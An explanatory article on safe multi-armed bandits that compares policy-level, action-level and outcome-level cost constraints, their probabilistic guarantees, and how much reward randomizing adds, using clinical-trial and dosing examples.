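# Bandit safety constraints on a randomized policy's expected cost and on the actions actually taken

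## What does it mean to keep a bandit's cost below a limit in every round?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, in practice an algorithm, picks one of several options in each of T rounds and receives a random reward. The learner does not know the options' average rewards in advance and can estimate them only by trying the options. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), so researchers call the options arms or, more generally, actions. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the field back to work by Thompson in 1933. The basic difficulty is that trying a little-known arm uses up a round that the learner could have spent on the arm that looks best so far.

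In a safe or constrained bandit, each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the learner must collect as much reward as possible while holding the cost below a known limit. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) illustrates this with a clinical trial. The arms are drugs and dosages, the reward is the patient's improvement, and the cost is side effects such as headache or nausea. Patients respond differently, so both the reward and the cost are random, and an arm's average cost is an average over the population. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2025) includes the example of a company deciding how to send notifications from its app. The reward is the customers' engagement, and the cost depends on the chance that a customer tires of the messages and opts out.

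The limit in these problems applies to each round separately, whereas two related families of problems constrain running totals. In a knapsack bandit, every pull uses part of a global budget, and the learner tries to earn as much as possible before the budget runs out. In a conservative bandit, the learner's accumulated reward must never drop below a fixed fraction of what a baseline would have earned. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, point out that a learner facing a limit on total cost can "bank" low-cost rounds and later "spend" the surplus on high-reward actions that exceed the limit. That may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but not in a clinical trial, where one patient's placebo does nothing to offset the next patient's overdose.

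A limit on cost "in every round" is ambiguous because a round's cost can be defined in more than one way. If the learner uses a randomized policy, the limit could apply to the policy's expected cost, the expected cost of the action it selects, or the cost that then occurs.

### The parts of the problem

Each action a has a mean reward r(a) and a mean cost c(a), which is its average cost over many uses. The learner knows the threshold τ but not the means. An action is unsafe if c(a) > τ. The learner may choose an action directly, or it may choose a mixed policy π, a probability distribution that assigns probability π(a) to each action a, and draw an action from it.

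The constraint applies from round 1, when the learner has no data. Most formulations therefore give the learner a safe action, which it knows from the start to have a mean cost below τ. For the company with the app, this could be its present notification strategy. The safety gap is τ minus the safe action's mean cost, and it gives the learner room to try other actions. Some models include a safe action by construction. In the dosing model in *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), for example, a dose of zero produces zero cost.

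In an example from Chen and colleagues, arm 1 has mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0, and arm 2 has mean reward 1 and mean cost 1. All costs lie between 0 and 1, so arm 1 always costs 0 and arm 2 always costs 1. With the limit τ = 0.1, arm 1 can serve as the known safe action, with a safety gap of 0.1, while arm 2 has the highest possible cost.

Now let a mixed policy play arm 2 with probability p and arm 1 otherwise. Its expected cost is

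(1 − p)·0 + p·1 = p,

and its expected reward is

(1 − p)·0.5 + p·1 = 0.5 + 0.5p.

The reward rises with p, so if the limit applies to the policy's expected cost, the best choice is the largest p allowed, which is τ. With τ = 0.1, the best mixed policy plays arm 2 one time in ten.

### One round in order

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett give an algorithm for a finite number of arms whose rounds show where chance enters.

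1. The learner estimates every arm's mean reward and mean cost from past rounds. It adds a margin for error to each estimated cost, and the result is a pessimistic cost estimate, an upper confidence bound that the true mean is unlikely to exceed. The margin shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often.
2. The learner fixes a mixed policy πₜ, the one that promises the most reward among those whose pessimistic expected cost is at most τ.
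3. The learner draws an action Aₜ from πₜ.
4. A reward and a cost Cₜ occur. The cost equals c(Aₜ) plus noise that averages out to zero, such as the difference between this patient and the average patient.

In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives information about the current case, such as a patient's test results, before step 2. An algorithm that never randomizes is the special case where πₜ puts all its probability on one action.

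Chance enters in three places. Noise in earlier rounds affects the accuracy of the estimates in step 1, the draw in step 3 is random by design, and the cost in step 4 has its own noise. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) uses notation that separates these sources. The action is a function of the history Hₜ of past observations and a separate random variable Uₜ, the learner's own source of randomness, while the current round's noise is not an input to that function.

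### Three constraints

The policy-level constraint limits the mean cost averaged over the mixed policy:

Σₐ πₜ(a)·c(a) ≤ τ in every round t.

The average here is over both the random choice of action and the noise in the cost. In the running example, the policy that plays arm 2 with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.9·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1, exactly the limit, in every round, including the rounds in which it plays arm 2. This formulation goes back to *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020, published in 2021), which limits the expected cost "of the constructed policy (not the pulled arm)".

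The action-level constraint limits the mean cost of the action actually drawn:

c(Aₜ) ≤ τ in every round t.

The action-level constraint averages over the noise in the cost but not over the random draw of the action, so in the example a learner must give arm 2 zero probability. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, imposed such a constraint a year before the policy-level version appeared. They worked with linear bandits, in which a list of features describes each action and the mean cost is a linear function of those features with unknown coefficients. In its opening phase, their algorithm draws actions at random, but only from a set in which every action is safe, so the constraint holds whichever action is drawn.

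The outcome-level constraint limits the cost that occurs:

Cₜ ≤ τ in every round t, either always or with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ is a small number fixed in advance. Nothing averages out. The running example cannot separate this constraint from the action-level one, because its costs have no noise, but a small change does. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction, scored as cost 1, in one patient out of twenty, and cost 0 in the rest. Its mean cost is 0.05, so with τ = 0.1 it is a safe action. The patient who has the reaction nonetheless bears a cost ten times the threshold. Dragazis and Pacchiano proposed the probabilistic form for cases in which the action affects the spread of the cost as well as its mean. In their model a higher dose raises the average toxicity and also makes the individual patient's toxicity less predictable.

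All three can be written in terms of the single quantity Cₜ, and this makes the relation between them plain:

| Constraint | What must be at most τ | What the average runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-level | E[Cₜ given Hₜ] | the draw of the action and the noise in the cost |
| Action-level | E[Cₜ given Hₜ and Aₜ] | the noise in the cost |
| Outcome-level | Cₜ | nothing |

Each successive row of the table applies the requirement later in the round, when more of the randomness has been resolved. If every action a policy might draw is safe, the policy is safe too, but a safe policy can still draw an unsafe action, as arm 2 shows.

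Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett present the policy-level constraint as a relaxation of the action-level constraint. They argue that requiring a safe action in every round often makes a learner too conservative, and that the looser requirement would be acceptable in many applications in exchange for more reward. Chen and colleagues object that the looser requirement defeats the purpose of a per-round constraint. They argue that the best mixed policy in their example is safe only in aggregate, and that a learner that imitates it will keep exposing patients to arm 2.

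Gangrade and Saligrama distinguish hard from soft enforcement of the action-level constraint. Hard enforcement requires the action in every round to have mean cost at most τ. Soft enforcement allows violations, but their sum must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Each round adds max(c(Aₜ) − τ, 0) to this sum, so rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it. Only hard enforcement needs a known safe action.

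### The benchmark changes with the constraint

Researchers measure a learner against a benchmark, the best policy or action that someone who knew all the means could choose without breaking the constraint. Regret is the total expected reward that the learner loses relative to this benchmark over T rounds. Under the policy-level constraint the benchmark is the best mixed policy π* with expected cost at most τ, and the regret is

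Σₜ [ r(π*) − r(πₜ) ], where r(π) = Σₐ π(a)·r(a).

Under the action-level constraint the benchmark is the best safe action a*, and the regret is

Σₜ [ r(a*) − r(Aₜ) ].

In the running example, π* earns 0.55 per round and a* (arm 1) earns 0.5. A learner that plays arm 1 for 1,000 rounds has zero regret against the action-level benchmark a*, but a regret of 50 against the policy-level benchmark π*. Because the benchmark depends on the constraint, a regret bound proved under one constraint is not directly comparable with a bound proved under another.

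### Two meanings of "with high probability"

Nearly every guarantee in this literature holds "with high probability", usually written as probability at least 1 − δ, but the phrase has two different meanings.

In most papers on safe bandits, the probability in the guarantee covers errors in estimating the mean costs. In the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, for example, the learner uses the data so far to build a confidence set, a set of values for the unknown coefficients that contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds at once. After the opening phase, it plays only actions that would be safe under every value in the set. Every one of these actions has a mean cost within the limit if the set contains the true values, but the guarantee does not hold otherwise. The probability does not cover how far an individual cost may differ from its mean.

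The policy-level constraint is also guaranteed only with high probability. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm considers permissible in any round has an expected cost of at most τ. The labels in the 2025 paper by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett are therefore somewhat misleading. They call the action-level constraint the "high probability" setting and the policy-level constraint the "in expectation" setting, but both constrain mean costs and both can fail through bad estimates. The difference is that only the policy-level constraint averages over the random draw of the action.

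It also matters whether the probability applies to each round or to the whole run. Khezeli and Bitar define safety round by round, and they state it for rewards that must stay above a floor. Turned around for costs, their condition is

P( c(Aₜ) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with the probability taken over everything that determines the action, the learner's own randomness included. Read literally, and with δ = 0.1, this condition admits the policy that plays arm 2 one time in ten, since the action drawn is safe with probability 0.9. A guarantee for all rounds together does not admit it: the chance of getting through even 50 rounds without drawing arm 2 is 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one percent.

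In a few papers, the phrase covers the noise in the cost itself. Dragazis and Pacchiano require P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ and write δ′ for the chance that the learner has misjudged the mean. The chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances (a union bound), so the probability of exceeding the limit in a given round is at most δ + δ′. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) gives a related guarantee for total cost. It constrains expected costs, and a separate corollary bounds the probability that the costs summed along an actual run exceed their limit.

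The same probability gives very different guarantees in the two roles. Suppose it is 0.05 and each trial has 1,000 patients. If 0.05 is the chance of an estimation failure over the whole run, at least 95 percent of such trials would never use a drug whose mean toxicity is above the threshold. If it is the tolerance for noise in each round, the constraint allows about 50 patients in a single trial to suffer toxicity above the threshold, even if the learner knows every mean exactly. More data narrows the confidence set but does not make an individual patient's toxicity more predictable, so the only remedy in that model is a lower dose.

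## What does a limit on expected cost promise about a single round?

In a single round, the policy-level constraint limits the probability that the learner draws an action whose mean cost is far above τ, but it puts almost no limit on the probability of drawing one whose mean cost is slightly above τ. Over many rounds, the constraint also makes the average cost per round unlikely to go far above τ.

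### Which constraints imply which

Suppose that the cost never exceeds the limit, so that Cₜ ≤ τ with probability 1. Averaging over the noise cannot raise it above τ, and therefore

c(Aₜ) = E[Cₜ given Hₜ and Aₜ] ≤ τ

for every action that the policy might draw. Outcomes that are always safe thus imply safe actions. If every action with positive probability is safe, then

Σₐ πₜ(a)·c(a) ≤ Σₐ πₜ(a)·τ = τ,

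because the probabilities add up to 1. Safe actions thus imply a safe policy. This step needs every possible draw to be safe. A learner that happens to draw a safe action from a policy that also contains unsafe ones has only been lucky.

Neither implication holds in reverse. In the earlier examples, a safe policy can play arm 2, and a safe drug can occasionally cause a serious reaction.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call one problem a conservative approximation of another if every policy that meets the first problem's constraint also meets the second's. In their models the cost is a fixed function of the situation and the action, with no noise, so safe actions and safe outcomes are the same thing. In a bandit with noisy costs, a safe action can still have an unsafe outcome.

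If the outcome-level constraint tolerates a small failure probability δ, it no longer implies a limit on expected cost. The constraint P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ limits how often the cost exceeds τ but not by how much. An action that costs 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05 satisfies the constraint for δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, but its mean cost is 5.

If costs cannot exceed 1, the damage is limited. The cost is at most τ when the constraint holds and at most 1 when it fails, so

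E[Cₜ] ≤ τ·P(Cₜ ≤ τ) + 1·P(Cₜ > τ) = τ + (1 − τ)·P(Cₜ > τ) ≤ τ + δ(1 − τ).

An action that costs exactly τ with probability 1 − δ and 1 otherwise reaches this bound. With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its mean cost is 0.145. The algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano avoids the problem by keeping the mean plus a positive margin for noise below τ.

The same calculation applies to guarantees in which randomly drawing an unsafe action counts toward the allowed failure probability. A policy that draws an action of mean cost 0.1 with probability 0.9, and arm 2 otherwise, is safe with probability 0.9 in Khezeli and Bitar's sense. Its expected cost is 0.19, which violates the policy-level constraint.

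A safe mean cost does not imply the probabilistic outcome constraint either. An action that costs 0.11 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean cost of 0.099, which is below τ = 0.1, but its cost exceeds τ in 90 percent of rounds. So when δ is above zero, neither the action-level nor the outcome-level constraint implies the other.

### How often can the drawn action be unsafe?

Let s be any number above τ, and assume that no action has a negative mean cost. Each action with mean cost at least s adds at least s times its probability to the policy's expected cost, and the other actions cannot reduce the total. The policy-level constraint therefore gives

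s·P(c(Aₜ) ≥ s) ≤ Σₐ πₜ(a)·c(a) ≤ τ,

and hence

P(c(Aₜ) ≥ s) ≤ τ/s.

If individual costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality gives P(Cₜ ≥ s) ≤ τ/s, where Cₜ is the cost that occurs in round t and τ is the limit on expected cost. For example, a cost at least ten times the limit has probability at most one tenth.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. If one arm has zero cost and another has mean cost s, a policy that plays the second with probability τ/s has expected cost (τ/s)·s = τ, so it is permissible and reaches the bound exactly. The table gives the results for τ = 0.1. Its last column is the share of unsafe rounds times s − τ, the amount by which the unsafe arm's mean cost exceeds the limit.

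| Mean cost of the unsafe arm | Largest share of rounds in which the policy can play it | Average excess over τ per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 0.11 | 91% | 0.009 |
| 0.101 | 99% | 0.001 |

As s approaches τ, the bound approaches 100 percent and becomes useless. An arm of cost 0.11 is unsafe by definition, yet a policy can play it in about 91 percent of rounds and still have an expected cost of 0.1. If this arm has mean reward 1 and the zero-cost arm has mean reward 0.5, the best policy under the constraint plays the unsafe arm as often as the constraint allows.

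The constraint does limit the average excess over τ, shown in the last column. For costs between 0 and 1, this average is at most τ(1 − τ), which is 0.09 here, because max(c − τ, 0) ≤ (1 − τ)c for every such cost c and the policy's expected cost is at most τ. Large violations must therefore be rare. But the excess can still add up to 0.09T over T rounds, which grows too fast even for soft enforcement of the action-level constraint.

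Both the zero-cost arm and the ban on negative costs matter. If the cheapest arm has mean cost m, applying Markov's inequality to c(a) − m gives

P(c(Aₜ) ≥ s) ≤ (τ − m)/(s − m).

With m = 0.05, the policy can play arm 2 in at most 5.3 percent of rounds instead of 10 percent. With m = τ, it cannot play an unsafe arm at all, because no arm has a mean cost below τ to offset the excess. Negative costs let the policy play unsafe arms more often. If one arm has mean cost −1, a policy can play it 45 percent of the time and arm 2 the other 55 percent, and the expected cost is still 0.1.

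The same gap between an average and a single case appears in sequences of decisions. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies Markov decision processes, where each action affects the situation the learner faces next. It notes that a policy with a small expected cost can still have a considerable probability of producing an unsafe sequence.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If expected damage is limited to c, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and damage averages 5 units per run. But a run has no damage with probability 1/6 and more than 5 units with probability (5/6)⁶, about 33 percent. The chance of at least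 10 units is about 16 percent, while the upper bound from Markov's inequality is 50 percent.

An agent that goes left exactly five times and then right has the same average reward and damage as the other policy, but its damage never exceeds 5. The variation in the other policy's damage therefore brings no extra reward. A constraint on expected damage does not distinguish between the two policies.

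### What does the limit guarantee over many rounds?

The random draws and the noise in the costs tend to average out over a long run. To measure how far they do, let

Dₜ = Cₜ − E[Cₜ given Hₜ]

be the difference between the cost in round t and the cost expected just before the draw. Given the history, Dₜ has mean zero in every round. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. It need not consist of independent terms, which matters here because the learner changes its policy in response to past results.

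If costs lie between 0 and 1, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance that the differences add up to a large number:

P( Σₜ Dₜ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2ε²/T).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(T ln(1/δ)/2). The policy-level constraint keeps the sum of the expected costs at or below τT. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₜ Cₜ ≤ τT + √(T ln(1/δ)/2).

For T = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on total cost is about 1,000 + 152. The second term grows only with the square root of T, so the bound per round gets closer to τ as the run gets longer. It is about 0.25 after 100 rounds and 0.1015 after a million. If the learner's cost estimates have a chance δ′ of failing at some point in the run, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

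The concentration inequality that bounds the total cost from above also bounds it from below. In the running example, the total cost equals the number of times the learner plays arm 2. A learner that uses the best mixed policy in all 10,000 rounds plays arm 2 at most 1,152 times with probability 99 percent, and at least 848 times with the same probability. Hundreds of patients therefore almost certainly receive the unsafe arm, even if the learner knows every mean exactly.

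A constraint on only the total cost would allow a worse pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that, in their example, the best policy under a total budget of τT plays arm 2 for the first τT rounds and arm 1 after that. In a trial with 10,000 patients, the first 1,000 would all receive the unsafe drug.

Wachi and colleagues help explain why by proving that, for non-negative costs, a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit on each step's cost, with a threshold equal to the remaining budget. In the trial, this threshold starts at 1,000. No patient's cost can exceed 1, so the per-step limit has no effect until the budget is nearly gone.

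The policy-level constraint sets the same threshold τ in every round, and the learner cannot carry forward an unused allowance, so the concentration bound applies to any stretch of rounds as well as to the whole run. In the first 1,000 rounds, the total cost is at most 148 with probability 99 percent, whereas the budget allows 1,000. The trial contains 9,001 stretches of 1,000 consecutive rounds, and dividing the 1 percent failure probability equally among them gives a bound of about 183 that holds for every stretch at once.

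The policy-level constraint is stronger than a budget of τT on the *expected* total, because the per-round limits add up to τT. It does not imply a strict budget on the actual total. A policy at the limit in every round will exceed a total of 1,000 in about half of all runs, usually by a small amount. A learner with a strict budget would have to switch to the zero-cost arm before going over.

Some researchers apply the limit to the benchmark in every round but to the learner only in the long run. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, do this for contextual bandits in which the cases can arrive in any order. Their benchmark is a mixed policy that must meet the policy-level constraint for every case. They measure how far each of the learner's costs is above or below the limit τ, and judge its safety by the sum of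 these differences over the run. The learner does not need to know a safe action.

Sarkar and Sinha prove that the expected regret and the expected total violation both grow no faster than √K·T^(3/4)·U^(1/4), where K is the number of actions and U bounds the total squared error of the method that predicts rewards and costs. If U grows slowly enough, the violation per round tends to zero. But the bound can be loose for shorter runs. At T = 10,000, the factor T^(3/4) alone is 1,000, which equals the entire allowance τT in the running example.

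In this total, low-cost rounds can also offset high-cost ones, so a small value does not show that each round's policy met the limit. The difference in treatment can also make regret negative, as Sarkar and Sinha observe. In the running example, the benchmark earns 0.55 per round, or 5,500 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that plays arm 2 in 1,100 rounds earns 5,550. Its regret is −50 because it exceeded the total cost allowance by 100.

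The result improves if the benchmark meets a stricter requirement, that its cost never exceeds the limit. Sarkar and Sinha can then count only the positive part of each relative cost, which is always zero for the benchmark. Rounds below the limit no longer offset rounds above it, and both bounds fall to roughly √(KTU), apart from logarithmic factors in the violation bound. In the running example, always playing arm 1 meets the stricter requirement. Each play of arm 2 adds 0.9 to the violation, so the bound forces arm 2's share of rounds towards zero, but it does not guarantee that any particular round is safe.

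### In each round, or in all rounds together?

A guarantee with probability 1 − δ in each round limits the average number of failures. If the chance of failure is at most δ in every round, the expected number of failed rounds is at most δT, however the failures depend on one another. The chance of at least one failure in the run is much less certain. The union bound gives only

P(at least one failure) ≤ δT.

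With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, this upper limit is 1, so it excludes nothing. The chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if failures are independent, 1 percent if they always occur together, and 100 percent if every run contains exactly one failure in a random round. Errors in estimating means tend to occur together, because misleading early data can make the learner misjudge the same action many times. Failures caused by noise in individual costs are usually closer to independent.

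A learner can turn per-round guarantees into a guarantee for all rounds together by reducing the permitted risk over time. Khezeli and Bitar let the learner choose a separate risk level δₜ for each round. If these levels sum to at most δ, then by the union bound, the probability that every round is safe is at least 1 − δ. One suitable choice is δₜ = δ/(t(t + 1)), which sums to δ over all rounds. For δ = 0.05, the permitted risk is 0.025 in round 1 and about 0.000005 in round 100.

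If the mean reward is above the required fraction of the baseline's in every round, the running total must be as well, which is the guarantee of a conservative bandit. The reverse does not follow, since high rewards in early rounds can make up for a later round below the required fraction.

Wachi and colleagues describe the corresponding method for sequences of decisions. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a designer can control the probability by limiting the expected number. This is safe but can exclude good policies. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of entering an unsafe state and stays there for 100 steps if it does. The expected number of unsafe visits is 1, although 99 percent of runs contain none.

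Limiting the probability of exceeding a cost threshold τ is harder than limiting the expected cost. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, small errors in the learner's model can change which policies are permissible, because they move probability from one side of the threshold to the other. If τ = 0.1 and the cost is always 0.11 instead of 0.10, the expected cost rises by only 0.01, but the probability of exceeding τ rises from 0 to 1.

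The guarantee of Pacchiano and colleagues covers the policies in all rounds jointly, but not the actions drawn from them. To have a 95 percent chance of never playing arm 2 in 1,000 rounds, a learner would have to reduce the probability of playing it in each round from 0.1 to about 0.00005. The learner's expected reward would then be 0.500025 per round, compared with 0.5 for always playing arm 1 and 0.55 for the best mixed policy.

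## How much reward does randomizing add?

For a learner that knows all the means, the value of randomizing is the difference between the two benchmarks. For each limit τ, let

S(τ) = the largest r(a) among actions with c(a) ≤ τ,

M(τ) = the largest Σₐ π(a)·r(a) among mixed policies with Σₐ π(a)·c(a) ≤ τ.

In the running example, arm 1 is the only safe action when τ < 1, so S(τ) = 0.5. The best mixed policy plays arm 2 with probability τ, so M(τ) = 0.5 + 0.5τ. The gap is τ/2, which is 0.05 at τ = 0.1 (0.55 against 0.5) and almost 0.5 just below τ = 1. At τ = 1, arm 2 becomes safe and both benchmarks equal 1.

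All of this extra reward comes from unsafe draws. Suppose a policy draws an unsafe action with probability p, and let r_max be the highest mean reward of any action. The safe draws earn at most S(τ) on average and the unsafe ones at most r_max, so

r(π) − S(τ) ≤ p·(r_max − S(τ)).

A policy that never draws an unsafe action therefore cannot have a higher expected reward than the best safe action. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.1·0.5 = 0.05, which equals the entire gap.

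### A step function and its concave envelope

With finitely many arms, S is a step function that jumps when τ reaches the mean cost of a better arm. M is the concave envelope of S, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below S. On a graph of reward against cost, each arm is a point, and the mixtures of two arms form the line segment between their points. The envelope follows the highest of these segments, then stays level from the best arm onwards.

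In the proof, τ can take any value at or above the lowest mean cost, so at least one arm is always safe.

1. M is nowhere below S, because a mixed policy may put all its probability on the best safe action.
2. M is concave. If π₁ meets the limit τ₁ and π₂ meets the limit τ₂, a learner can use π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise. The combined policy has expected cost at most qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₂, and its reward is the same weighted average of the two rewards.
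3. No smaller concave function will do. Let g be any concave function that is nowhere below S, and let π be a best policy for τ, with expected cost C ≤ τ. Each action is safe when the limit equals its own cost, so r(a) ≤ S(c(a)) ≤ g(c(a)). Averaging over π and using the concavity of g gives M(τ) ≤ Σₐ π(a)·g(c(a)) ≤ g(C). Finally, g(C) ≤ g(τ), because a concave function that once started to fall would keep falling and eventually drop below S.

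A test problem from Pacchiano and colleagues shows how much reward randomizing can add. It has four arms with mean rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Arm 4 has a higher mean reward and a lower mean cost than arms 2 and 3, so only arms 1 and 4 matter.

| τ | Best safe action earns | Probability of arm 4 in the best mixed policy | Best mixed policy earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
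| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.19 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0 |

Randomizing adds no reward once the arm with the highest reward is safe. At smaller values of τ, it adds reward except where τ exactly equals the cost of an arm on the envelope. Pacchiano and colleagues ran their algorithm on these four arms with τ equal to 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Arm 4, which has the highest reward, is safe at all four values, so randomizing never improves the benchmark in this experiment.

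M has no jumps, so it is much less sensitive than S to small changes in the costs. If arm 4's mean cost were 0.201 instead of 0.2, the best safe action at τ = 0.2 would earn 0.1 instead of 0.7, while the best mixed policy would still earn about 0.697.

### Why two arms are enough

Finding the best mixed policy is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximize Σₐ π(a)·r(a)

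subject to Σₐ π(a)·c(a) ≤ τ, Σₐ π(a) = 1, and π(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

However many arms there are, some best policy uses at most two. To see this, suppose a best policy plays three arms with positive probability. Change their probabilities by small amounts d₁, d₂ and d₃, chosen so that

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0 and d₁c₁ + d₂c₂ + d₃c₃ = 0.

Suppose a best policy gives three arms positive probability. Some nonzero shift in these probabilities leaves their total and the expected cost unchanged, because those two conditions are only two linear equations in three unknowns. The shift must also leave the expected reward unchanged, since otherwise it or its opposite would improve on the best policy. The learner can therefore continue the shift until one probability reaches zero, leaving at most two arms.

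If the two arms have costs c₁ < τ < c₂ and the policy uses the whole limit, the probabilities are

π(1) = (c₂ − τ)/(c₂ − c₁) and π(2) = (τ − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

For the running example, this gives 0.9 and 0.1. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a learner can solve the program by checking each arm alone and each pair of arms. With 20 arms, there are 210 candidates. The learning algorithm in the next section solves the same program with estimates in place of the means.

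With m constraints, the same argument has m + 1 equations, one for each cost and one for the total probability. Probability can always be shifted if a policy uses m + 2 arms, so m + 1 are enough. *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) derives this count by treating the unused part of each limit as a virtual arm. At most m + 1 real and virtual arms are needed, so each limit the policy does not fully use lowers the maximum number of real arms needed by one.

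With two constraints, the best policy may have to mix three arms. Suppose a placebo has no reward and no side effects, drug A has reward 1 and always causes nausea, and drug B has reward 1 and always causes headaches. If the limit on each side effect is 0.1, the best policy gives each drug with probability 0.1 and the placebo with probability 0.8. It earns 0.2, while no allowed mixture of only two arms earns more than 0.1. In 20 percent of rounds, twice the share in the running example, the patient receives a drug that exceeds one of the limits.

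The best mixture need not include the best safe action. Tang and colleagues observe that adding an arm with known means can bring other arms into the optimal mixture. Suppose a learner with τ = 0.1 has only arm 2 and a drug with mean reward 0.52 and mean cost 0.1. Its best policy always plays the drug, because any use of arm 2 would push the expected cost above the limit. If arm 1 becomes available, the best policy drops the drug and mixes arms 1 and 2 to earn 0.55. Arm 1 earns less than the drug, but its zero cost lets the policy sometimes play arm 2 while staying within the limit.

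### The price of the limit

A second way to solve the program puts a price λ ≥ 0 on cost. For any policy that meets the limit,

Σₐ π(a)·r(a) ≤ Σₐ π(a)·[r(a) + λ(τ − c(a))] ≤ maxₐ [r(a) + λ(τ − c(a))].

The first step holds because the policy's expected cost is at most τ, and the second because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on M(τ). In the running example with λ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.55 for arm 1 and 1 − 0.5·0.9 = 0.55 for arm 2, so no permissible policy can earn more than 0.55. The best λ is also the slope of the envelope, so raising τ by 0.01 would add 0.005 to the reward.

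The final maximum is over single actions, so the bound also applies without randomizing. In that case, the best achievable value is 0.5 and the lowest upper bound is 0.55, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) proves that in its control problems, the improvement from randomizing equals the duality gap. Its introductory example has two paths, and the better one breaks a 1 percent limit on risk. Choosing randomly between them can satisfy the limit and still improve on always taking the safer path.

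In economics, *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (Kübler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the relation to compute the best random solution. The method solves a series of problems without randomization, adjusting λ each time, and builds the random solution from the results. Applied to income tax, it shows that a random schedule can produce more welfare than the best fixed one when people differ both in productivity and in how strongly their hours of work respond to wages.

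### When can the average action replace the draw?

Some actions are quantities, such as a dose, or lists of quantities, so a learner can average them. Let ā = Σₐ π(a)·a be the average action of a mixed policy π. Suppose the set of actions is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Then ā is itself an available action. If the mean cost is a convex function of the action and the mean reward a concave one, Jensen's inequality gives

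c(ā) ≤ Σₐ π(a)·c(a) ≤ τ and r(ā) ≥ Σₐ π(a)·r(a).

The average action ā is thus safe and has at least as much expected reward as the policy. Since this holds for every permissible policy, S(τ) = M(τ), and the learner gives up no expected reward by playing ā instead of drawing an action from the policy.

Randomizing can add reward even when the set of actions is convex. The table compares two ways of using a drug whose dose x can be anything from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.1. In all four cases the full dose has reward 1 and cost 1.

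| Mean reward | Mean cost | Largest safe dose | Reward from that dose | Reward from a full dose one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | √x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| x² | x | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| x | x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x | x² | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1 |

Randomizing increases reward in the first row because even a small dose causes substantial side effects. It increases reward in the second row because small doses hardly work. It reduces reward in the last row because side effects are mild until the dose is high.

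Amani and colleagues use a convex set and linear functions, as in the third row, so their action-level constraint has the same benchmark value as a policy-level constraint would.

The linear case also makes it simpler to search for a mixed policy over infinitely many actions. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023) observe in *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* that a policy's reward and cost then depend only on its average action. A learner can first find the best average in the convex hull of the action set, which consists of all the averages a policy could have, and then find actions that produce it. If the actions have d features, d + 1 actions are enough by Carathéodory's theorem. A linear program over these actions has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 of them, so the earlier result holds for any set of actions, convex or not.

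### A fifth of a dose, or a full dose one time in five

Suppose reward and cost are both proportional to the dose, and a full dose has mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0.5. With τ = 0.1, a learner can give every patient a fifth of a dose, or give each patient a full dose with probability 0.2 and no dose otherwise. Both policies have expected reward 0.1 and expected cost 0.1.

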